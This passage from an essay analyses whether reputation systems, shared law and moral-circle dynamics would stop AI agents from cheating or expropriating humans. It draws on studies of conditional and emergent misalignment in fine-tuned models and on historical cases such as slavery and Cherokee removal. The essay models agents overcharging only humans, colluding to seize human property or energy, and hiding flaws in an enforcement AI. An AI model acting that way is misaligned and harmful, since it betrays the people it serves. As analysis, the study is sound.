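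Models may therefore have learned from human writing that someone who does one kind of harm is likely to do others. This could favour humans over animals, because in the stories people write, a character who swindles people is usually a villain and one who eats chicken usually isn't. A model that learned to exploit its human customers might take on more of a villain's traits than a person does by working on a farm.

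These experiments support something closer to Kant's claim about hardening than to the claim that an act reveals character, because training on bad conduct caused the wider change. A developer who trains an agent to exploit human customers may well produce one that also deceives other agents, and Birch would be wise to avoid that agent. But if Elm's operator simply instructed an ordinary model to overcharge humans, the fine-tuning results don't show that Elm would also overcharge Birch. Domingues and colleagues measured eight behaviours, none of which was cheating another agent.

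Comparisons between models that nobody has deliberately corrupted come closer to Birch's situation. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 leading models in 904 realistic scenarios and found that models that did well in one category, such as honesty, tended to do well in others, such as not manipulating people. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) found that scores on 33 alignment evaluations had a common structure across models. So Elm's treatment of Nadia could help Birch choose between Elm and Cedar if they run on different models, but these correlations can't show which is safer if they run on the same one.

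Bad conduct can also be limited to one type of case. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were for fish dishes containing poison. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of questions, such as what to do when bored on a road trip. When the researchers changed the road trip to a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned. A model that learned from examples to be honest with agents and to exploit humans might likewise limit its exploitation to humans. Its treatment of Nadia would then be a poor guide to its treatment of Birch.

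### When agents have better evidence

Nadia's complaint is less useful to an observer that can find out directly how Elm treats agents. Suppose Elm's long record with other agents makes Birch 98 per cent sure that Elm is trustworthy. Even at the favourable rates of 10 and 60 per cent, one robbery of a human lowers that only to 89 per cent, far above the one third at which Birch would stop dealing with Elm. Evidence of character would therefore protect humans mainly from newcomers, because other agents would keep dealing with an agent that had a long, clean record with them even after it robbed a human.

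People discount a weak signal in the same way when they can see a stronger one. *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) describes a two-stage experiment. In the first stage, some players could pay to punish a person who had refused to share money with someone else, some could share money themselves, and some could do both. In the second, a partner who knew what the player had done decided how much money to send the player. The experimenters tripled that amount, and the player decided how much to return.

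| What the player had done | Extra money the partner sent | Extra money the player returned |
|---|---|---|
| Punished, with no chance to help | 16 points | 8 points |
| Punished, with a chance to help too | 4 points | No reliable difference |
| Helped, with no chance to punish | 39 points | 25 points |
| Helped, with a chance to punish too | 37 points | 22 points |

The figures are percentage points, compared with players who had not punished or had not helped. Punishing a selfish person was a sign of trustworthiness, and partners treated it as one, but it lost most of its value once they could see whether the player helped others. Agents that can check thousands of a peer's past deals, or read its code, may have so much direct evidence that they ignore how the peer treats humans. The code might even reassure them. If Birch could read a rule in Elm's instructions to overcharge only humans,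 it would know that the robbery was no threat to agents.

Jordan and colleagues also offer a reason for Birch to penalize Elm publicly. In their model, punishment signals trustworthiness because trustworthy people tend to lose less overall by punishing, for instance because they gain more from preventing harm to others. Birch could show its own honesty by turning down a profitable contract with Elm. A bad rating on the ERC 8004 registry would be much less convincing, since it costs a few cents at most and a dishonest agent could post one just as easily. Birch would also need an audience that saw the robbery as selfish, and the bystanders in Papua New Guinea spent less on punishment when the victim was an outsider.

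Direct evidence has gaps, however. Birch may see only the name of Elm's model, not its instructions, and a clean test record can mislead. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90 per cent insecure code and 10 per cent ordinary helpful answers. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of standard questions, but to 25 per cent when the researchers told it to format its replies like code. A complaint from Nadia could be the first sign of a fault the tests missed. Birch would still have to judge whether the fault appears only when the client is human.

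## Whether agents could exempt humans from rules they need themselves

Even if Birch knew that Elm cheats only humans, it might want Elm punished. Agents that trade with strangers need a rule against cheating. If making an exception for humans would weaken that rule, agents would have to protect Nadia too for their own safety.

In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson argued that human safety depends most on sharing laws with robots. This mattered more to Hanson than making robots weak, stupid and easy to kill, as most of Hanson's students wanted, or giving them the right values, as experts at a workshop wanted. Hanson compared the choice to picking a country to live in, where a sensible migrant looks for law-abiding people who make good trading partners and worries less about their values. Once robots far surpass people, the choice is more like picking a country to retire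 to. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mostly need neighbours who respect their property. Hanson argued that humans could live comfortably on their savings if robots used the same law with humans as among themselves. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson added that trade, contracts and treaties already keep the peace between people who look and act differently.

Robots might not meet the condition that they use the same law for humans as for themselves. They might have a separate law for humans, or none.

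### Two claims about cooperation

In *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?*, McCluskey replies to Scott Sumner's suggestion that agents become more ethical as they become more intelligent. McCluskey splits the suggestion into two claims. The first is that the entities that dominate the future will cooperate, partly because their ethics will be at least as advanced as ours. The second is that they will cooperate with humans too.

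McCluskey thinks it more than 90 per cent likely that cooperators will dominate. The trends that economists study support this claim, and fairly objective measures such as economic output and life expectancy can test it. But people judge the widening of moral concern by today's standards, so a passing fashion would look like progress. McCluskey thinks that costs and benefits have driven most of the widening, and expects humans' place to depend on how much it costs to deal with them and on whether AIs have relevant altruistic goals. Greater intelligence doesn't seem to have improved how people treat cats and chickens, though greater wealth has helped a little.

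Agents might also include humans in their rules in a way that people would dislike. McCluskey notes that parents increasingly restrict children's freedom to wander, like zookeepers who put safety before happiness, and can imagine AIs treating adults the same way. Such AIs might ruin the reputation of an agent that robbed Nadia but approve of one that stopped her from spending her own money.

Cooperation among agents therefore protects humans only if agents have a reason to apply the same rules to humans. Humans might remain useful or dangerous enough for agents to want them covered. Or agents might find that they can't exclude humans without endangering one another.

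### What humans could offer or threaten

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, expect humans to stay useful. Under present law, an advanced AI would belong to a company that could shut it down or reprogram it. If the AI's goals differed from the company's, each side would do better to attack whatever the other did, although both would be better off at peace. Salib and Goldstein would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue. Both sides could then profit from a long series of small trades, which an attack would end. Each side would then do best to keep the peace, unless it expected the other to attack.

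Trade could continue even if AIs were better than people at everything. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose goal is to find prime numbers and that is short of computer chips. Using chips to steer repair robots would leave fewer for finding primes, so the AI may prefer to pay people to maintain its servers. But if the AI is short of energy, which people also need, it would do better to take the energy and let them starve.

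War can also destroy so much that both sides prefer peace. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, each side has an even chance of winning a war that would destroy 20 per cent of all resources. Each can expect an average of 40 per cent of the original resources from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives them more. This protects humans less as AIs grow stronger. If AIs had a 95 per cent chance of winning and the war would destroy only 2 per cent of resources, they would expect 93.1 per cent from fighting. Leaving aside the gains from trade, they would prefer peace only if humans settled for less than 6.9 per cent.

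This case for shared law doesn't depend on what agents think of one another. Salib and Goldstein discuss the legal scholar Robert Ellickson, who argued that reputation and informal norms settle disputes well in small, close-knit communities. They expect the AI economy to be too large and impersonal for that, and therefore to need formal law. If they are right, Nadia's access to a court may matter more than Elm's rating.

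*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* argues that AI-only groups would outcompete mixed groups unless the humans added something, and Hendrycks doubts that humans will have much to offer. A fair social contract might not help either. The philosopher John Rawls proposed choosing society's rules without knowing one's own place in it, but people who try this rarely imagine that they might be a cow, and AIs might be just as unlikely to imagine being human. Hendrycks advises against giving AIs rights for the next several decades because rights would limit people's influence over which AIs spread. Salib and Goldstein would grant basic rights as soon as AIs can use them to their own benefit.

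In the main published reply, *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich dispute the evolutionary part of this argument. They argue that selection need not give AIs the drives for dominance and self-preservation typical of evolved creatures. In *Will humanity be subjugated by superintelligent AIs*, Boudry argues that animal domestication is a better analogy. People bred dogs to be friendly and obedient, and could select AIs for helpfulness even in a competitive market. According to Boudry's *What Does AI Want?*, three biologists and AI scholars have since warned of "evolvable AI" in *PNAS* and rejected the more hopeful view.

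Domestication could produce agents that care about humans even when humans can't repay them, a possibility that Hendrycks's argument about reciprocity leaves out. But people also breed dogs to guard a house and bite strangers. Customers who choose agents for getting them good deals will select for loyalty to the customer, which doesn't protect Omar, whose guesthouse Elm lied about.

### Why an exception might be dangerous

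Even if Hendrycks is right that humans will have nothing to offer, agents might still hesitate to rob them. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* develops one reason from Hanson's proposal. The essay treats law as a commitment by a very large group to side with the victim whenever some members try to dominate others. A majority could drop humans from the commitment, but anyone who proposes this risks punishment before enough others have agreed. A successful raid would also give everyone more reason to expect others to join the next one, so many of those invited to the first raid should fear becoming the next victims.

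In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive applies this to people who no longer do any work that AIs want. Private and state property in Alaska is worth about $1 trillion, and the other 49 states could amend the constitution and take it. Guive thinks they refrain partly because they care about Alaskans, but mainly because nobody would feel their own property was safe afterwards. Unlike Salib and Goldstein's argument, this one doesn't depend on AIs having any use for human labour.

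Alaska is weak evidence about agents, though, because either fellow feeling or fear of precedent could explain why the other states leave it alone. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* acknowledges this problem and suggests looking at people whom the majority wouldn't mind robbing, such as criminals and hated minorities. Its untested guess is that law still protects them a good deal.

In *Give AIs a stake in the future*, Dwarkesh compares humans to pensioners. Americans with six-figure incomes give up roughly a fifth of their income to support old people, mostly because paying is easier than emigrating or becoming an outlaw. But unlike taxpayers, who expect to grow old themselves, agents don't expect to become human. A reader commenting on the essay adds that humans would need to keep political power, which groups have rarely done after losing economic power.

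*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects the argument from precedent. If you saw a man take eggs from a hen in his barn, you wouldn't conclude that he was a thief. Likewise, it argues, AIs could respect one another's property and take ours without contradiction, and they would much prefer this to a system in which slow, stupid primates owned most of the Earth.

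The hen example shows that a long-established exclusion need not worry those whom the rules protect, but no law has ever recognized a hen as the owner of her eggs. Humans already own property under the law that AIs would inherit, so excluding humans would mean that agents see other agents take that property away. That is closer to the Alaska case, at least until the new arrangement has lasted long enough to seem normal.

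### What a single standard rules out

In Masuda's model, agents can exclude humans and keep helping one another unless observers use a single rule for all three of their judgements.

The table shows what remains possible when some of these judgements must follow the same rule. It covers only the stable cases in which insiders always help one another.

| Judgements that must follow the same rule | Stable outcomes other than full cooperation |
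|---|---|
| The donor's own group on treatment of insiders and of outsiders | Helping outsiders half the time |
| The donor's own group and other groups on treatment of outsiders | Never helping outsiders |
| The donor's own group on treatment of insiders, and other groups on treatment of outsiders | Helping outsiders half the time or never |
| All three | None |

If agents use a single rule for all interactions, excluding humans is self-defeating. Agents can sustain help among themselves only if refusing to help a recipient in good repute damages an agent's own reputation. Under the same rule, an agent that refuses to help a human loses standing among its peers when humans as a group are in good repute.

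This supports the argument from precedent only if agents can't use separate rules. Masuda assumes that observers use a single rule, and nothing in the model makes them adopt it. Even a single rule doesn't guarantee cooperation, because a population where nobody helps anyone is stable under every norm in the model.

The model's rules also depend only on what the donor did and the recipient's reputation, whereas real rules have other conditions. Agents might agree that buyers must check the terms before they pay, and that a seller who states the price somewhere in the contract has done nothing wrong. The rule applies equally to everyone, but an agent can read a long contract in a second and Nadia can't. Elm could then overcharge her under the rule that agents use among themselves, without anyone making an exception for humans.

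### How easily agents could draw the line

*Might law save us from uncaring AI* argues that a clear boundary makes an exception to the rules easier in two ways. Agents on one side will expect others on that side to join in, so each has less to fear from taking part. The exception will also look like a special case, so further exceptions will seem less likely.

Some measures that protect people could make humans easier to distinguish from agents. If websites kept out bots by requiring proof that a living person controls an account, Elm could use the same proof to identify clients it could cheat safely. The law already distinguishes humans from AIs, to the AIs' disadvantage, by treating AIs as property. The essay warns against separate laws for humans and robots, and Guive argues that denying AIs rights gives them a reason to unite against humans.

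Agents would find it harder to apply different rules to humans where humans and agents are mixed together. If Nadia books through Birch, Elm may not know whose money it is taking. Dwarkesh expects thousands of firms to become hybrids of human and AI workers. If agents also came to own shares in such firms, another agent could hardly steal from the human shareholders without also stealing from the AI ones. But shared ownership protects only the owners, so a firm could still overcharge Nadia if she were just a customer.

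Humans get only limited protection when an agent can't tell whether a client is human. In the earlier hotel example, cheating earned Elm 2 more than an honest booking, and a good score was worth 3 if partners always learned of the cheating. Suppose agents always punish Elm for cheating an agent and never for cheating a human. If a share a of its clients are agents and it can't tell which, it loses an average of 3a by cheating. Elm will be honest with all its clients only if 3a > 2, so more than two thirds of them must be agents.

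### Who would be next

Birch's reasons to fear being next depend on its strength. In a hypothetical world with three tiers, everyone's strength is proportional to their property, and the stronger side wins any fight.

| Tier | Members | Property of each member | Property of the tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest agents, including Elm | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| Middle agents, including Birch | 40 | 1 | 40 |
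| Humans, including Nadia | 200 | 0.1 | 20 |

The strongest agents want to take everything humans own. If the middle agents stand aside, the strongest beat the humans 40 to 20 and end up with 60, enough to take the middle tier's property next. If the middle agents defend the humans, the strongest face a combined strength of 60 and lose. The middle agents could also join the attack and demand half the proceeds, which would leave each tier of agents with 50.

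An equal split leaves the middle tier less safe than it looks, because the tier has lost an ally. The strongest agents now need to bribe only one middle agent to outweigh everyone else, whereas before the attack they would have had to bribe 11.

Say that defending the humans costs the middle agents 5 and leaves them safe with 35. Joining the attack gives them 50, which they later lose with probability p. Defending is better if

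35 > 50(1 − p), or equivalently p > 0.3.

The strongest agents could try to lower p by promising to stop at humans. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that agents could inspect one another's minds, which would let Birch check the promise. Guive doubts that this would work well, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves. The strongest agents and Birch might instead build a new AI to enforce their agreement, but the strongest agents could hide a flaw in it that Birch, the less sophisticated party, would miss.

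Whether Birch has reason to resist also depends on how the strongest agents justify the attack. If they say that only AIs can own property, Birch is clearly safe because it is an AI. If they say that humans are too weak or too slow to use their property well, Birch's tier has good reason to resist, because it is the next weakest and the same argument could be used against it.

The balance of power stops protecting humans once they own very little. Suppose the strongest agents own 40 units of resources, the middle agents 58 and humans 2. Taking everything from humans would raise the strongest agents only to 42, so the middle agents would still be stronger. Their only selfish reason to defend humans would then be fear that the precedent would be used against them. But they would also gain little by joining in. If they expected to gain 1 unit by joining in and to lose 1 by defending humans,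 a chance of more than about 3 per cent of being next would make defence worthwhile.

An alliance can't help if the strongest agents own more than half of everything. Hendrycks proposes that AIs cooperate against any AI that seeks too much power, but warns that this fails when one agent is more powerful than the rest combined, and that it would be catastrophic if the AIs colluded against humans. Both dangers are worse if agents can copy themselves. A million copies that act together count as one very strong agent, which is partly why Salib and Goldstein oppose giving AIs a right to reproduce.

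Even when defence is worthwhile for the middle tier, each member would rather leave the fighting to the others. Reputation could help, because refusing to deal with a robber is usually easier than fighting one. The middle agents would also have to lower the reputation of any member who kept trading with the strongest agents.

Elm's theft of one hotel payment is too small to affect the balance of power in any of these cases, so Birch's only reason for concern would be the precedent. Birch has little to fear from that if every agent understands that the exception covers only humans.

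## How moral circles have widened and narrowed

Human communities have often kept strict rules among themselves but denied outsiders their protection for generations. Slaveholders in Maryland honoured their debts to one another while taking enslaved people's labour, and settlers in Georgia respected one another's fences while taking other people's land. Some of these exclusions ended, and some later returned.

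A moral circle is the set of beings whose interests a community treats as mattering for their own sake. Mistreating someone outside the circle can still damage a person's reputation. In April 1834, people who came to put out a fire at Delphine LaLaurie's house in New Orleans found enslaved people whom she had chained and tortured. The discovery ruined her reputation. A crowd wrecked the house, and LaLaurie escaped to France. The authorities took the injured people to the city jail, where crowds came to look at them. The victims gained no rights, and slavery in the city continued as before.

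Mistreating people inside the moral circle may also go unpunished. Many shoppers care about children who sew clothes abroad but don't know which brands employ them, so those brands lose no customers.

In *Beyond the Expanding Circle*, Ruiz (2026) separates a moral circle's width (who is in it) from its depth (how much weight each member's interests get). Women, for example, almost always had some moral standing, and much of their progress came from their interests getting more weight. Ruiz also thinks that communities have given some beings negative weight, as when people regard the destruction of enemy soldiers as good in itself. Agents could therefore agree that humans matter and still think a small gain for an agent outweighs a large loss for Nadia.

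### Does the circle expand?

The Victorian historian W. E. H. Lecky thought that concern for others begins with the family and spreads to a class, a nation, all humanity and finally animals. Peter Singer developed this idea in *The Expanding Circle* (1981) and attributed much of the widening to reasoning. He argued that people who defend their conduct to their neighbours must offer reasons the neighbours can accept, so "it benefits me" isn't enough. They then have trouble explaining why those reasons should apply only within the group. If Singer is right, agents that reason well might include humans in their moral circle even if humans had nothing to offer them. McCluskey attributes most of the widening to costs and benefits instead.

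In *The Narrowing Circle*, Gwern argues that people who believe the moral circle has expanded count the gains and overlook the losses. Ancient Greek cities consulted their gods on matters of state and treated offences against the gods as serious wrongs, while modern governments build over sacred places. Medieval courts sometimes tried rats and insects and acquitted them. People in many places once considered snakes holy but now see them as merely animals. Gwern also lists graves, fetuses and prisoners among those that have lost protection.

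The gods are a poor example of lost concern, since most people who ignore Apollo do so because they don't believe he exists. Gwern quotes C. S. Lewis making a similar point, that people who stop executing witches because they no longer believe in them have become more knowledgeable but not kinder.

Still, the example shows that a circle can shrink simply because people decide that a group has no interests, even if they think all interests matter. Defenders of slavery claimed that Black people felt less pain than white people. Agents might similarly conclude that human wishes are too inconsistent to count as interests, while still believing that they respect everyone's interests.

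Gwern also notes that the United States hasn't executed anyone for treason in decades, although people have spied on it for several countries. Gwern suspects that Americans can be this merciful because no traitor could now get the country invaded, and that they would stop being merciful if they faced a real threat.

### Threat and inclusion

Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), build a general theory on the same suspicion. Some species of water flea grow spines and helmets only if they detect predators in the water where they develop. Armour slows a flea down and uses energy, so it is worth having only where there is danger. Buchanan and Powell think that exclusive morality is also a conditional trait, which people develop when they see signs that outsiders may attack them, infect them or compete for their food. Where those signs are missing, hostility mainly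 deprives a group of trade, marriages and allies, and more inclusive norms can develop.

Buchanan and Powell call inclusive morality a luxury good because they expect it to be widespread and stable only where people are safe and fairly prosperous, though these conditions don't guarantee it. They cite an experiment in which one person proposes how to share a sum of money with a stranger, and both get nothing if the stranger rejects the offer. People from societies with developed markets tended to make fairer offers than people from societies without them. They also cite research linking xenophobia to economic downturns and disease outbreaks.

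Politicians can narrow a moral circle by making people believe that outsiders are dangerous, even if they aren't. Buchanan and Powell describe a manual that told teachers in Nazi Germany to teach children the Golden Rule, and to make clear that it applied only to "racial comrades". This example weakens the hope that agents would find such exceptions to general moral rules hard to keep.

The theory is difficult to test. A rich, safe society that excludes people doesn't count against it, since safety only makes inclusion possible. A circle that widened under severe threat would be harder for the theory to explain, but even then supporters could say that people hadn't felt the threat. Buchanan and Powell reply that a theory can be worth accepting because it explains many cases, even if no single observation would refute it.

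Gibbard, reviewing Buchanan and Powell's *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, finds the pattern plausible but the mechanism unclear. Buchanan and Powell give much of the credit to people's ability to examine and revise their norms. But people can also revise their norms for the worse, and Gibbard asks why some moral thoughts convince them and others don't. The same gap affects any prediction about AI agents, because knowing that agents can criticize their own rules doesn't tell us whether they would end up including humans in their moral circle.

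In another review, Brownstein and Kelly (2019) say *The Evolution of Moral Progress* relies too heavily on explicit reasoning. They think successes that look sudden, such as abolition, depended on norms and institutions that built up over a very long time. They also defend special concern for family, friends and neighbours, saying it is part of a good life and need not lead to hostility.

Sauer (2019) makes the most practical objection in *Butchering Benevolence: Moral Progress beyond the Expanding Circle*, which is that if inclusion requires peace and prosperity, it will fail in poor and violent places, where excluded people need it most. Sauer would rather build institutions that make people behave well whatever they feel. By the same argument, agents would be most likely to exclude humans from their moral circle when the two were competing for something scarce, such as energy. A payment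 system that returns Nadia's money automatically would still work then, even if the agents' goodwill failed.

### Reputation among slaveholders

Frederick Douglass was born into slavery in Maryland in 1818, and his owner's family sent him to Baltimore as a boy. In *Narrative of the Life of Frederick Douglass, An American Slave* (1845), he wrote that slaveholders in the city had neighbours who owned no slaves and could hear the cries when a slave was beaten. Few slaveholders would risk "the odium attaching to the reputation of being a cruel master". Above all, they wanted people to know that they fed their slaves properly, and most of them did. Douglass had no wish to flatter slaveholders, which makes his testimony more believable.

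Thomas Hamilton enslaved Henrietta, who was about 22, and Mary, who was about 14, in his house across Philpot Street from Douglass. Mrs Hamilton sat in the middle of the room with a whip beside her and struck them as they passed. Douglass was in the house nearly every day. He felt the festering sores on Mary's head and saw her compete with pigs for scraps in the street. Neighbours could see her too, and they called her "pecked" more often than they used her name. Douglass mentions no one who stopped the beatings. Fear of a bad reputation may have led slaveholders to feed most of the enslaved people in Baltimore, but it did not protect Mary and Henrietta.

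Plantations had fewer outside witnesses. On Colonel Edward Lloyd's largest farm, an overseer named Austin Gore began to whip a man named Demby, who ran into a creek and stood there up to his shoulders. Gore called him three times and then shot him dead. Douglass reports that many people saw the killing, but they were enslaved, so they could not sue or testify against a white man.

Lloyd did hear of the killing and asked Gore to explain. Gore answered that if one man could refuse a whipping and live, others would copy him, until the slaves were free and the whites enslaved. Lloyd accepted this and kept him on, and Gore's fame as an overseer spread. Gore had excused a murder with the argument from threat that Buchanan and Powell describe. Buchanan (2020), in *Précis*, a summary of a later book, notes that tribal thinking turns disputes into emergencies in which ordinary moral limits no longer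 apply.

So Demby's death was unknown only to people who might have objected. The men whose opinion affected Gore's career knew about it and thought no worse of him. White neighbours did object to another killing, in which a Mrs Hicks beat to death a cousin of Douglass's wife. The girl, who was 15 or 16, had gone several nights without rest and had fallen asleep while minding Mrs Hicks's baby. A warrant was issued for Mrs Hicks's arrest, but it was never served.

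A reputation for cruelty could even be profitable. Douglass's owner later hired him out to Edward Covey, a poor farmer known for "breaking" young people who resisted. Douglass wrote that this reputation was of immense value to Covey because it got his land worked at much less expense. Owners chose Covey for his record of breaking people, and a rating system is meant to let its users choose by record in the same way.

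The historical record supports much of this. The editors of Douglass's papers have traced several of the people he named in census and local records. According to their notes on FromThePage, a Maryland law of 1715 let courts free an enslaved person whose owner repeatedly withheld food, shelter or rest. But someone had to bring the case, and enslaved people had almost no legal way to do so. Owners punished enslaved people far more often than the state did and probably more harshly, according to the same notes, though mutilation had mostly ended by the mid-nineteenth century.

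In other cities, slave owners who cared about appearances moved violence out of sight. Owners in Charleston could pay the city's Work House to whip enslaved people for them. A respectable owner in Baltimore could feed an enslaved family well and then sell its children to one of the port's slave traders.

A judge once relied openly on reputation to protect enslaved people. In 1829 John Mann, who had hired an enslaved woman named Lydia in North Carolina, shot and wounded her as she ran from a beating. A local jury convicted him of assault, but the state's Supreme Court overturned the verdict because Judge Thomas Ruffin held that a master's power had to be absolute. Ruffin expected owners' self-interest, affection and "the frowns and deep execrations of the community" to restrain cruelty. Lydia's neighbours had shown their disapproval by convicting Mann, and the court removed the only penalty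 they had imposed.

### How Britain abolished slavery

The campaign against the British slave trade is the best-known widening of a moral circle. Twelve men, nine of them Quakers, formed a committee in London in 1787, but Africans who had survived slavery were already campaigning. In 1781 the crew of the slave ship *Zong* threw more than 130 captives into the sea, and the ship's owners claimed insurance for them as lost cargo. The courts treated the case as an insurance dispute. Olaudah Equiano, who had bought his own freedom, told the English campaigner Granville Sharp about the killings, and Sharp tried and failed to have the crew prosecuted for murder.

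The drowned captives could not complain, and the court had considered their treatment only to decide who should pay. Equiano and Sharp publicized the drownings as evidence of a crime. Equiano published his life story in 1789 and toured the country to sell it. Buchanan and Powell note that such books and speeches countered the claim that Africans were not rational enough to have rights. Campaigners also gave clergymen ready-made sermons against slavery and circulated drawings of the conditions on slave ships. The most famous drawing, a plan of the ship *Brookes* with hundreds of bodies packed side by side, was based on measurements a naval officer had taken in port. Because printing was cheap and literacy was widespread, this material reached people across the country.

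Boycotts let people act without waiting for Parliament. In 1791 the pamphleteer William Fox calculated that a family using five pounds of sugar a week could prevent the enslavement or murder of one person by giving it up for 21 months. By one estimate 300,000 people stopped buying West Indian sugar. Many were women, who could not vote but often decided what their households bought. They imposed a financial penalty on planters they would never meet, whether or not the planters agreed with them.

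In 1792 about 390,000 people signed petitions against the slave trade, and the House of Commons voted to end it gradually. The campaign stalled after war with revolutionary France began in 1793, as opponents used the war and the uprising in the French colony of Saint-Domingue to portray abolitionists as dangerous radicals. This fits the claim that threat narrows concern, but Parliament banned the trade in 1807, during the war with Napoleon. Abolitionists had prepared the way a year earlier by using the wartime threat themselves, presenting a bill as a measure against enemy colonies.

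Slavery itself continued in the colonies until enslaved people made it harder to sustain. In Saint-Domingue they defeated French and British armies and founded Haiti in 1804. In December 1831 Samuel Sharpe, an enslaved Baptist deacon in Jamaica, organized a strike that grew into a rising of perhaps 60,000 people. Colonists killed or executed more than 500 of them, including Sharpe. White mobs also wrecked the chapels of British missionaries, some of whom went home and told Parliament what they had seen. Parliament passed the Slavery Abolition Act 20 months after the rising began.

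The same revolt frightened white Jamaicans into greater brutality but persuaded many people in Britain, who were in no danger, that slavery could not last. A theory of threat therefore has to specify who feels threatened. If humans resisted agents that mistreated them, those agents might respond as the colonists did, while agents with nothing at stake might take the humans' side. *Moral Spillover in Human-AI Interaction* (Manoli and Pauketat, 2023) describes a less hopeful finding, that people saw a mistreated robot that fought back as more abusive than a mistreated human who did the same.

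Historians disagree about how much abolition cost Britain. Eric Williams argued in 1944 that the West Indian sugar economy was already declining, so the country gave up little. Seymour Drescher replied in 1977 that the slave trade was thriving when Parliament banned it. If Drescher is right, a public can widen its moral circle even when doing so is expensive. But when Parliament voted to end slavery in 1833, it still put slaveholders' interests first. It granted them £20 million, about 40 per cent of a year's government spending. The people they had enslaved received nothing, and most had to keep working for their former owners as "apprentices" until 1838.

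### The end of Reconstruction

In the United States, the moral circle widened by law after the Civil War, then narrowed again within a generation. Constitutional amendments made formerly enslaved people citizens and gave Black men the vote. About 2,000 Black men held public office during Reconstruction, the period when the federal government enforced these rights in the South. White paramilitary groups murdered voters and officials, and Northern support for enforcement faded. In 1877 federal troops stopped protecting the last Republican state governments in the South. Southern states then built the system of segregation and disfranchisement called Jim Crow. Louisiana had 130,334 registered Black voters in 1896 and 1,342 in 1904. White mobs lynched more than 4,000 Black people in the South between 1877 and 1950.

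The system also depended on punishing white people who treated Black people as equals. In 1870 the Ku Klux Klan murdered John Stephens, a white state senator in North Carolina whom Black voters had helped elect. George Washington Cable, a New Orleans novelist and Confederate veteran, called for equal civil rights in 1885. Southern newspapers denounced him, and he moved his family to Massachusetts. Kentucky banned racially mixed schools in 1904 and fined Berea College $1,000 for continuing to teach Black and white students together. In 1920 Mississippi made it a crime to publish arguments for social equality.

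This pressure lasted well into the twentieth century. In 1954 Carl and Anne Braden, who were white, bought a house in a white suburb of Louisville, Kentucky, for Andrew and Charlotte Wade, a Black couple, and transferred it to them. Neighbours burned a cross and shot at the house, and somebody later dynamited part of it. No court convicted anyone of the bombing, but a jury convicted Carl Braden of sedition. He lost his newspaper job and spent months in prison before a higher court overturned the verdict.

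Stern judging works the same way, since it penalizes helping anyone with a bad reputation. Even white Southerners who disliked segregation had reason to comply, because they could lose their friends, jobs or lives if they didn't.

Perceived threats, many of them invented, also helped narrow moral circles. In 1898 a coalition of Black and white voters governed Wilmington, North Carolina. Democratic newspapers spent months portraying Black men as a danger to white women. In November armed white men burned the office of Alexander Manly's *Daily Record*, the city's Black newspaper, and forced the elected government to resign. They killed at least 14 Black people, and probably many more, and drove leading Black citizens and their white allies out of town.

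Buchanan and Powell's account fits Wilmington well, because people with power had an interest in spreading false fear. They describe segregationists using a version of this tactic in the 1950s and 1960s, when they blamed "outside agitators" for the civil rights movement. But Wilmington's white Democrats also wanted the offices the coalition held. Greed can narrow a moral circle without fear, though fear makes it easier to recruit others.

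### Land taken under law

The Cherokee Nation had more of the usual protections than most victims of colonial dispossession. By 1828 it had a written constitution and a newspaper in Cherokee and English with readers far beyond Georgia. Thousands of Americans petitioned Congress on its behalf. Congress still passed the Indian Removal Act in 1830, by 102 votes to 97 in the House.

Settlers wanted the Cherokee's land in Georgia, where prospectors had found gold. The state barred Cherokee people from testifying in most cases against white people, then surveyed their land and gave it to white citizens through a lottery with eligibility rules, numbered tickets and penalties for fraud. Georgia also sentenced Samuel Worcester, a white missionary who sided with the Cherokee, to four years' hard labour for living among them without a state licence. Worcester won in the US Supreme Court in 1832, but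 this did not stop the removal of the Cherokee. In 1838 soldiers forced about 16,000 Cherokee people from their homes, and roughly 4,000 died in camps or on the way west.

Georgia's settlers watched their government take farms from recognized Cherokee owners, yet they went on trusting one another's titles. This is strong evidence against the idea that agents would leave human property alone for fear of setting a precedent. Everyone could see that the exception covered the Cherokee and that white Georgians would not be next. The taking also began long before anyone could treat the exclusion of the Cherokee as an old custom.

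### Conditions that recur

| | Could others see the treatment? | Could victims be heard? | Allies in the dominant group | What better treatment would cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore, 1820s and 1830s | Yes | Hardly | Some disapproving neighbours | Little for food, much for freedom |
| Lloyd's plantation | Rarely | No | None with power | Control over forced labour |
| Britain, 1787 to 1833 | Increasingly | In print and on tours | Many, and well organized | £20 million, and dearer sugar |
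| The South after 1877 | Yes | Less and less | Few, and often punished | Political power and cheap labour |
| Georgia in the 1830s | Yes | In print, hardly in court | Many elsewhere, few locally | Land and gold |

Visibility helped in Baltimore because some onlookers disapproved and because food was cheap, but it did little by itself. Public records of how agents treat humans would likewise help only if some of the agents reading them objected to mistreatment.

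Victims needed to reach people who could penalize their abusers. Equiano reached British readers who could stop buying sugar. The witnesses to Demby's murder had nobody to tell who could punish the killer. Speaking up was also dangerous. The *Narrative* exposed Douglass to recapture because he was still legally a slave, so he sailed to Britain and stayed there until friends bought his freedom. Nadia may need protection from retaliation as much as a complaint form.

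Allies mattered most where they could act without losing everything. British abolitionists risked ridicule, whereas John Stephens risked his life. In a community of agents, one useful sign of how safely allies can act would be whether an agent that sided with a human kept its partners afterwards.

The other factors seem to have achieved less when treating people decently meant giving up something valuable. The Cherokee had publicity, a newspaper, allies and a favourable ruling, but still lost to people who wanted their land. Reputation is most likely to protect humans when treating them decently takes little sacrifice, as when an agent only has to book the room that Nadia paid for. It would protect them much less if agents wanted the land or electricity that humans depend on.

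### Where the comparison with AI agents fails

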